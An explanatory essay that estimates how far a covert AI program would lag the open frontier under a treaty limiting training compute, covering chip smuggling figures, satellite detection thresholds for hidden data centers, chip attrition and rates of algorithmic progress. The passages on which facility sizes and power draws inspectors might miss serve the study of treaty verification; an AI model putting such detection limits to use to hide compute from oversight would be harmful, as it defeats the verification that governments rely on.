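# How far a covert AI program would lag the open frontier as algorithms and chips improve

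## What does it mean for a covert program to lag the frontier?

A covert AI program is AI development that a government or company hides from inspectors and rivals. Such programs matter mainly because they could undermine proposed international agreements to slow or halt the most advanced AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit large training runs until AI development can proceed safely. In *Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project also offers as a policy recommendation, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every mental task) until 2040.

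How badly a covert program would fail depends on how far it lags the open frontier. The open frontier is the most capable AI that declared projects have developed, whether or not they publish their models or research. A covert program would lag largely because it could use only the computing power it could conceal.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the calculation used to train or run AI. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and researchers measure the compute it takes in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. When a developer does not report the total, outsiders can estimate it from the hardware. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, does this by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilization, which is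 the share of peak speed that a real run achieves (typically 30 to 50 percent). ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. At 30 percent utilization, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 60,000 times as much.

FLOP measure how much computation a job took. Analysts measure the size of the fleet that did it in H100-equivalents, or H100e, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis,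 has about 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The number of FLOP a fleet performs also depends on how long it runs and how fully its chips are used. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 100,000 of them at 40 percent utilization perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days.

A given amount of compute also goes further as methods improve. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. The name is a little misleading because much of the gain may come from better training data, as Epoch AI argued in a newsletter, and here better data counts as a better method. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. Suppose a developer has 10^25 FLOP for training and someone finds a method that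 halves the compute needed. The developer can now train a model that would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method, so its effective compute has doubled while its physical compute is unchanged.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model, while cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation. Together they can cut training costs dramatically. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 percent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

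Growth factors multiply, so it is easier to express them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and add. According to Epoch AI, the compute that developers use to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If better methods also halved the compute needed each year, that would add 0.3, and effective compute would grow by one order of magnitude, or tenfold, every year. The yearly halving is a round number for illustration, and most measured rates are faster.

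### Why agreements rest on compute

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a proxy for limits on dangerous AI. Ideally, an agreement would restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by requiring an international body to approve the evidence for a project's safety before it could go ahead, but the paper argues that the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to do this.

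In practice, such a limit would be a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which the agreement forbids or monitors training. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They think inspectors could enforce the threshold because AI chips are expensive and specialized, frontier development takes thousands of them, and few suppliers make them, so inspectors can track new chips from the factory. Algorithms have none of these properties, and can be stored in a file or remembered by someone who changes jobs. The draft treaty also restricts research, but inspectors would have to enforce that part through interviews, whistleblowers and similar sources.

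Scher and colleagues would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at 40 percent utilization they would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A violator who wants results sooner has to hide much more hardware.

A covert program is hard to hide for the same reasons that make the limit enforceable. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's proposal, points out that most AI chips sit in data centers the size of small cities that draw the output of entire power plants. Nobody can take over one of these unnoticed. A covert program has to divert chips before the count begins, smuggle them afterwards or make its own, and every additional thousand chips adds to the electricity, purchases and staff that might give it away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker,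 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centers, including large collections of chips scattered over many places, as a separate task from checking declared ones. It aims to detect activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A program below that scale would be far from the frontier, where single sites now hold more than a million H100e.

The covert penalty is the speed or capability a program loses because it must stay hidden. Besides limiting compute, secrecy can force a program to spread its chips across multiple sites, make it harder to recruit people who will keep quiet, and isolate it from other researchers. An estimate based on compute alone therefore probably understates the full penalty.

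### Gap, lag and catch-up time

"Two years behind" can mean several things. The economist Li Gan keeps them apart in a model of a leading and a following country (Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*), and the same distinctions suit a covert program:

- The capability gap is the distance between the covert program and the open frontier at one moment. It contains no time at all.
- The calendar lag is the time since the open frontier stood where the covert program stands now. It depends on how fast the frontier has been moving.
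- The catch-up time is the time the covert program needs to reach a frontier that has stopped moving. It depends on how fast the covert program will move from here on.

Suppose a covert program has a hundredth of the frontier's effective compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude. If the frontier has been gaining one order of magnitude a year, as in the example above, it was at the covert program's present level two years ago, so the calendar lag is two years. Now suppose an agreement stops the frontier, while the covert program keeps finding better methods that double its effective compute each year (0.3 orders of magnitude) and expands its stock of hidden chips by about a quarter each year (another 0.1). At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the program needs five years to reach the level where the frontier stopped, even though its calendar lag was two years when the agreement began.

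The two-year lag also applies to only one date. If the frontier had kept advancing, with both sides at the speeds just given, the gap would have widened by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and the program would have been 2.6 years behind twelve months later.

Gan gives a case in which the two times differ for another reason. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of methods from the frontier to other developers. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn from the leader, and the follower has to finish the distance on its own slower research. Gan took the six and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgments and fitted the model to them, so the 81 percent is not a measurement but roughly the value that makes those two numbers compatible. The follower is also not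 a covert program with a tiny share of the world's chips, but the mechanism would apply to any program that relies on the frontier for ideas. Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. If Gan's follower has the same compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months.

Effective compute is a convenient measure of the gap, but people care about what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that practical abilities may appear abruptly even though measured performance rises smoothly with compute. A hundredfold difference in effective compute might separate a system that can automate research from one that cannot, or it might separate two systems that are both good enough for a particular weapon.

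### Whether better algorithms shrink the penalty

Falling compute requirements do not necessarily eliminate the covert penalty, because better algorithms help the declared developers too. This holds even if training a dangerous model takes half as much compute every year, so that a small hidden stock of chips is eventually enough.

Pilz and colleagues split the result into two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time, for large and small actors alike. If a frontier developer has 100 units of compute and a covert program has one, a method that halves the compute needed raises their effective compute to 200 and two, and the ratio stays at 100. After seven such halvings, the covert program can use its single unit to train a model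 that used to take 100, but the frontier developer's effective compute has grown to 12,800 units.

Whether that counts as catching up depends on what one fears from the covert program. If the fear is that it will gain some fixed capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the access effect is what matters, and the penalty only delays the program. That delay may be useful. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to build defenses first, though they doubt that this works in biotechnology, where the attacker may have a large advantage. If the fear is that the program will overpower its rivals, the ratio matters more, and better algorithms that everyone shares don't change it.

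Better methods stop helping leaders and followers equally once the leaders approach the limit of possible performance. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then better methods have improved the best programs only a little while helping the rest a lot. Pilz and colleagues describe this as a performance ceiling, under which smaller actors gradually catch up. An agreement that stops the frontier would impose a legal ceiling only on those who obey it. The full gain from any better method that reached a covert program would then narrow the gap, so the question of how far the program would lag needs separate answers for a moving frontier and a stopped one.

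An estimate for either case needs three inputs. The first is the ratio of the frontier's compute to the covert program's, and any change in that ratio, since declared developers have been adding compute at a pace a covert program could hardly match. The second is the speed of algorithmic progress, which helps determine how fast the frontier advances while it is unrestricted and how fast a covert program can narrow the gap after the frontier is restricted.

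The last input is how much of that progress reaches the covert program. The simple version of the argument assumes all of it does, but Pilz and colleagues doubt this even for ordinary companies. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders have to wait for leaks, hire people who know the methods, or rediscover them. Some methods may also be worth less to a program that cannot train at scale. If only half of each yearly doubling, measured in orders of magnitude, reached the covert program, it would fall a further 0.15 orders of magnitude behind each year. That would add up to a factor of four after four years, on top of its shortage of chips.

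## How much compute could a covert program have, and how fast would it grow?

No international agreement of this kind is in force, so there is no record of how much compute violators manage to hide. The most detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 to set out Plan A. The group does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but *AI 2040* tries to predict what would follow if they did, including how one side might cheat on the plan's 2029 deal between the United States and China.

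The project's supplement on covert AI projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan.

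*Introducing Plan A* describes an estimate made largely by subtracting the chips that inspectors could find from the total. Inspectors could find the chips in giant data centers and trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. Together these chips make up about 98.5 percent of the total. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, gave a similar figure in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize: about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centers that their owners could declare. The remaining 1 to 1.5 percent is close to the top of the project's interval. It makes sense that the rest of the interval is lower, since some of the untraced chips will belong to small companies and universities rather than to a covert program.

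There are also two absolute estimates for the covert program, 500,000 and 1.5 million H100e, and they are compatible. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The 1.5 million (0.75 percent) is the project's median estimate of what China could divert, before accounting for the chance of detection. The 500,000 (0.25 percent) is the program's size in one branch of the scenario. It is a reasonable working figure, and 1.5 million is a more generous one, but neither is precise. The authors had differing intuitions about covert projects while writing and still describe the estimate as a best guess.

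If an agreement began earlier, a program that diverted the same share of chips would start with a much smaller stock. A quarter of one percent of the chips that existed at the end of 2025 was only about 50,000 H100e.

### What inspectors might miss

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that an unconcealed data center is mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, which draws roughly 10 megawatts (MW). They cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 became the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e.

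The 10,000 figure rests on one analysis of satellite images. Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't rule it out at 5 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research, but there are many more places to search at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100e.

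These limits apply to a single facility and do not cap what a whole program could own. To estimate that cap, Koopmanschap and Barten use production records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (These are probably H100e rather than individual chips, since the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100e.) Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which leaves something like a million unaccounted for.

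A million is about 5 percent of the total, several times the top of Plan A's interval. But Epoch AI's figure relies on public information, whereas Plan A's assumes that governments have signed an agreement and can demand sales records. The gap between 5 percent and 1.4 percent is therefore roughly the reduction the AI Futures Project expects from competent enforcement.

### What has already gone missing

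Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape a real control regime. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e anyway through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

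Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined the results. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of that total. US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of chips, or about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, appears to have imported about 111,000 H100e more than its data centers contain. Epoch AI lowered these numbers because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raised them to account for unreported smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

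Epoch AI made its second estimate, 700,000, by multiplying the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each handles. The two estimates roughly agree, which is reassuring, but the first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's median guess for that share is 25 percent, and it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

An agreement with inspectors should work better than export controls have. Nobody searches for smuggled chips inside China, where it is legal to sell them, and the buyers are many separate companies. A covert program would have to gather its chips for one purpose and then keep them hidden from inspectors. But export smugglers are mostly private traders, and a government with a year to prepare could be more capable. The smuggling record therefore makes a hidden stock of several hundred thousand H100e believable, but it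 doesn't establish that a government could keep one secret under inspection.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. If China still has a tenth of the total in 2029, a covert program with 500,000 H100e would be using one in 40 of the country's chips. At the top of Plan A's interval, it would be using one in seven, and the remaining declared stock would look noticeably smaller than expected.

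### Ratios to the world and to one developer

The table shows these sizes as ratios. For the end of 2025, it uses 20 million H100e for the world and 1.7 million for OpenAI, probably the largest single developer at the time, both from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). For 2029, it uses Plan A's 200 million and an assumed one-tenth share for the largest developer.

| Hidden compute | H100e | World total is larger by | Largest developer is larger by |
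|---|---|---|---|
| **End of 2025** | | | |
| Site mostly detectable without concealment (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 10,000 | 2,000 times | 170 times |
| Largest site they cannot rule out | 100,000 | 200 times | 17 times |
| Smuggled to China, low (Epoch AI) | 290,000 | 70 times | 6 times |
| Smuggled to China, median | 660,000 | 30 times | 2.6 times |
| Smuggled to China, high | 1.6 million | 13 times | 1.1 times |
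| **Start of 2029** | | | |
| Plan A, 0.1 percent | 200,000 | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| Plan A, scenario branch | 500,000 | 400 times | 40 times |
| Plan A, median before detection | 1.5 million | 130 times | 13 times |
| Plan A, 1.4 percent | 2.8 million | 70 times | 7 times |

The ratio to the largest developer is about a tenth of the ratio to the world because no company has more than a modest share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but it rents out much of this and uses some of the rest for products outside frontier AI, so its research lab DeepMind may have had no more than OpenAI. Meta also uses many of its chips outside frontier AI, to select what people see on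 Instagram.

Even the smaller ratio may overstate the declared developer's advantage in compute for research and training. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e include chips used to serve customers, which a covert program would not have. If a developer used half its chips to serve customers and the covert program used all of its chips for research and training, a ratio of 40 would fall to 20.

The leading developers' growing share of the world's compute pushes the ratio back up. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute, expand it a third faster than everyone else, and double their share in two and a half years. If the largest developer had a fifth of the world's compute in 2029 instead of a tenth, it would have 80 times as much as a program with 500,000 H100e.

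Under Plan A, the declared developers would also publish their research, so each could build on the others' experiments. The covert program's pace of research should therefore be compared with that of all the declared developers combined. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, which is 200 times the covert program's stock. The size of the covert program's largest training run is still better compared with that of a single developer.

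The program would still be large in absolute terms. At 40 percent utilization, 500,000 H100e would perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, more than three times the compute used to train Grok 4. Even 10,000 H100e would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about three days. A covert program could therefore break a strict limit with a single site near the detection threshold and still be far behind the frontier.

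### How fast the declared stock grows

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it doubles every nine months, or grows by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations.

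That figure covers new sales. The total stock, which matters more for the ratio, tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold (0.41 orders of magnitude) in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. Growth this fast can quickly dwarf any compute hidden earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips, more than the high estimate for all the compute smugglers brought into China through 2025.

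Plan A's figure of 200 million H100e is conservative by this standard. Reaching it from 20 million in three years requires growth of about 2.15-fold a year. At 2.6-fold a year, the world would have about 350 million H100e, and a covert program with 500,000 would have about 1/700 of the total.

The largest developers have grown faster still. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. Epoch AI doubts that this can last more than a few years. Once the leaders use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as total production. Spending on data centers is also already approaching $1 trillion a year.

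### Better chips for the money and for the power

This growth comes partly from higher spending and partly from better chips. A covert program could not easily match the higher spending, because larger purchases are harder to conceal, but better chips could help it too.

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more computing power each year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, so real workloads may benefit less.

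Performance per watt has improved a little more slowly. Leading AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024). That measurement predates most of the Blackwell chips, but OpenAI's more recent figures suggest a similar rate. Its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute by these capacities gives 0.50, 0.67 and 0.89 million H100e per gigawatt, an improvement of about a third each year. This is only a partial check, because Epoch AI derived its compute estimates from the power capacity, using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had.

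The slower of these trends is the relevant one for a covert program. A lack of money is unlikely to stop a government. At the prices Epoch AI uses, enough Nvidia GB300s to supply 500,000 H100e would cost about $5.6 billion for the chips alone, or perhaps $11 billion at a smuggler's markup. By comparison, Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent data center capacity.

Electricity is a harder limit because nearly all the power that enters a chip comes out as heat, and inspectors can look for both the power supply and the heat. At OpenAI's average efficiency in 2025, 500,000 H100e would need about 560 MW. If efficiency keeps improving by a third each year, the same compute would still need about 230 MW in 2029, more than 20 times the 10 MW at which satellite detection seems to become reliable.

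Suppose a program can draw no more than 100 MW without attracting attention. If chips halve in price and use as much power as before, the program saves money but cannot run more of them. If chips need half as much power for the same work at the same price, the program can double its compute.

One chip's advantage over another can be much larger per dollar than per watt. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in Epoch AI's data, partly because the calculation uses what Google pays its suppliers, while buyers of the H100 pay Nvidia's margin. Per watt, it delivers only about 1.7 times as much, based on the chip specifications Epoch AI lists. Huawei's Ascend 910C has the same power rating as an H100 and about 77 percent of the performance. A Chinese program that had to rely on chips like the 910C would get less compute from the same visible footprint,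 however cheaply it could buy them.

Koopmanschap and Barten's limits also change as chips improve. A satellite can detect a building and its heat but cannot count the operations inside. If 10 MW remains the smallest site inspectors can reliably find, the compute that fits below that limit grows by a third or more each year.

### A stock that cannot be replaced

Suppose inspectors track every new chip from the factory once an agreement begins, and the covert program has only the chips it diverted beforehand. Its stock can then only shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten, like Scher and colleagues, think such tracking is feasible today.

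How fast a covert program's compute would shrink as chips fail is uncertain. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3, during which a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If each interruption had destroyed one chip, the cluster would have lost about 17 percent of its chips in a year. Most interruptions do not destroy a chip, so the true rate is probably well below that. Ordinary servers seem to last longer. The paper also describes a two-year Microsoft test in which the comparison servers on land failed at a rate of no more than about 4 percent a year, although these were not AI chips running at full load.

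A program that started with 500,000 H100e and lost 5 percent a year would have about 390,000 after five years. If it lost 15 percent a year, it would have about 220,000. These losses equal 0.02 to 0.07 orders of magnitude a year, which is small compared with the growth of the declared stock. If the rest of the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, its ratio to the program's compute would rise from 400 to roughly 8,000 to 11,000 after three years, almost entirely because the program had not acquired new chips.

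Old chips would remain useful for some time. Past generations have stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years, according to IFP, a technology policy think tank. Commercial developers retire them partly because newer chips do more with the same power. A covert program without access to newer chips could run its old ones until they broke.

### A stock renewed within a fixed power budget

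Now suppose that tracking fails and the program can keep obtaining the latest chips, but it still does not dare to draw more power. Each year it replaces a quarter of its hardware, measured by power use, so every chip runs for four years. If each year's new chips are 40 percent more efficient than the previous year's, a stock that began at 500,000 H100e would reach about 670,000 after two years and 1.7 million after five.

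If the program replaced all its chips every year, it would reach 2.7 million after five years. With gradual replacement, growth is slower at first because most of the original chips are still running. After the fourth year the stock grows at the full 40 percent a year, but it remains about a third smaller than if all the chips were new.

In this case, the program would have to acquire about 1.9 million H100e of new chips over five years, nearly four times what it diverted at the beginning, while the chip supply was continuously monitored under the agreement. Every delivery would risk detection. The renewed stock is therefore closer to an upper bound for a program with a fixed footprint than to a likely outcome.

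A covert program would still lose ground to an unrestricted frontier. If its compute grows by 33 to 40 percent a year, it gains 0.13 to 0.15 orders of magnitude annually, while the world's stock has been gaining 0.41 and OpenAI's about 0.6. Relative to the program's compute, the world's would nearly double each year, and that of a developer growing at OpenAI's pace would roughly triple.

An agreement could change whether a covert program falls further behind on hardware. Plan A lets declared compute keep growing in monitored data centers, so a covert program would continue to fall behind. If an agreement instead froze the declared stock, a covert program with a steady supply of better chips would slowly gain on it, while one that could not replace its chips would keep losing compute.

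## How fast do algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability?

A covert program that cannot add chips can still adopt better algorithms. How much this helps depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and researchers disagree widely about that rate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. A hundredfold reduction would take a little over four years at the slowest rate and less than 14 months at the fastest.

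Researchers disagree partly because they measure two kinds of progress. Frontier progress is what better methods add to the largest training runs. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. If one developer first reaches a capability with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10^24, catch-up progress was tenfold that year.

Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only a list of models with their dates, scores and training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires comparing today's models with one that was never trained, using today's compute and last year's methods. Catch-up is probably also faster, because followers know the capability is possible, may learn how the leader achieved it, and can train their own models on the output of the leader's models.

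### The historical rate

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected test results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use 231, dating from 2012 to 2023. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text.

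Their method begins with a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as developers use more resources:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β determine how quickly the error falls as N and D grow, and E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became.

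The next step is to let methods improve over time. Ho and colleagues assume that each parameter and each word of training text becomes more useful every year at a steady exponential rate. A model from year Y then performs as though it had more of both than it really has:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. Ho and colleagues put these effective quantities into the scaling law and find the values that best fit the data. If newer models predict text better than older ones with the same number of parameters and amount of training text, the fitted values of a and b are positive.

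The last step is to add the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data, which gives the growth rate of effective compute because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted results they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 2.7, or 0.43 orders of magnitude, each year.

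The final version of the paper, which Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in late 2024, gives a similar estimate but with much more uncertainty. Its preferred formula now gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and the median across all the formulas is 7.5 months. The interval around the rounded figure of eight months runs from 2 to 22 months, so the compute needed could fall by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to 64 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a narrower range, a factor of 2 to 6 a year. It attributes this range to a 2024 study, and the range matches the interval in the first version of the paper.

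Even the central figure is open to doubt. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, it implies that better methods were worth about 22,000 times more compute, but Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho later called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's newsletter, and relayed a calculation by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. The true rate could also be higher than the estimate.

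The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out both post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems) and better ways of using a finished model. Much recent progress has come from these, so eight months may be too long for current models even if it was right for the period Ho and colleagues studied.

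### Retraining one small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides cleaner data, though on a tiny scale. Contestants race to train a language model with at most about 124 million parameters to a fixed accuracy on a fixed dataset, using eight H100s. Every record is fully documented, so nobody has to guess how much compute it took.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compared the records with the methods of 2019 and found that the compute requirement had fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or roughly 30 over seven years. Including better training data raises the total to a factor of about 300, or 2.2 a year. The data adjustment is uncertain because it depends on how OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, which the company never fully described.

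These rates probably understate progress for large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains in its own data to an architecture change that helps more as compute grows. A competition with a small fixed model would not capture such gains. On the other hand, some winning tricks may work only on models this small.

Another small project suggests a similar rate. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing time to train GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2's performance on reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical essay from February 2026, attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to fitting the software to the chips. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100 over seven years, or just under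 twofold a year.

The split is a rough guess by someone who disclaims any expertise in training language models. The essay claims more broadly that, apart from the switch to the Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), better core learning algorithms have probably raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or only about 30 percent a year. Better data and other changes would account for the rest of what people call algorithmic progress.

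### The price of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running models rather than training them. It multiplies archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the amount of text each model read and wrote while taking a benchmark. The amount of text matters because some newer models cost less per word but use many more words to reach an answer.

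Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how the price of a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Some of that decline came from competition, which lowers profit margins without improving algorithms. To exclude this effect, they looked separately at open-weight models, which sellers can't mark up much because anyone can download and host them. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about a factor of 3 per year.

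On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the remaining price decline was a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The rate also depended heavily on the score. Before adjustment for competition or hardware, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that the fall in running costs matches the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found for training only by coincidence. It attributes the fall mostly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, so the small models improve as the large ones do. If this is right, a covert program could run a capable model more cheaply each year, but only if somebody had first trained a larger one and the program could train a small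 model on its output or copy an existing small one.

### Catching up with an existing capability

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, lead author of the draft treaty discussed earlier. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

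Scher picks a score, such as 20, and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He fits a line through these models to estimate how fast the required compute fell, and repeats this for scores at intervals of five. The median is a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average that gives more weight to the scores with better data is about 60-fold.

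As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold in a year.

The individual rates range from 2 times a year at one score to 30,000 times a year at another. The line with the 30,000 rate starts with Grok 3, a very large model from xAI. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic's methods were probably already better when Grok 3 came out, and xAI had used more chips to make up the difference, so the rate overstates how fast methods improved.

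One critic argued that such cases account for the whole result. The developers of Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so anyone with ordinary methods would seem to catch up with them very quickly. Catching up with the more efficient models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google might take much longer.

Scher reran the analysis without the two models, and the average fell from 57× to 44× a year while the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim that these models drive the result, but noted that removing two models had lowered the average noticeably. This is a good reason to prefer the median. The critic still objected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks and that reasoning models need more compute to run.

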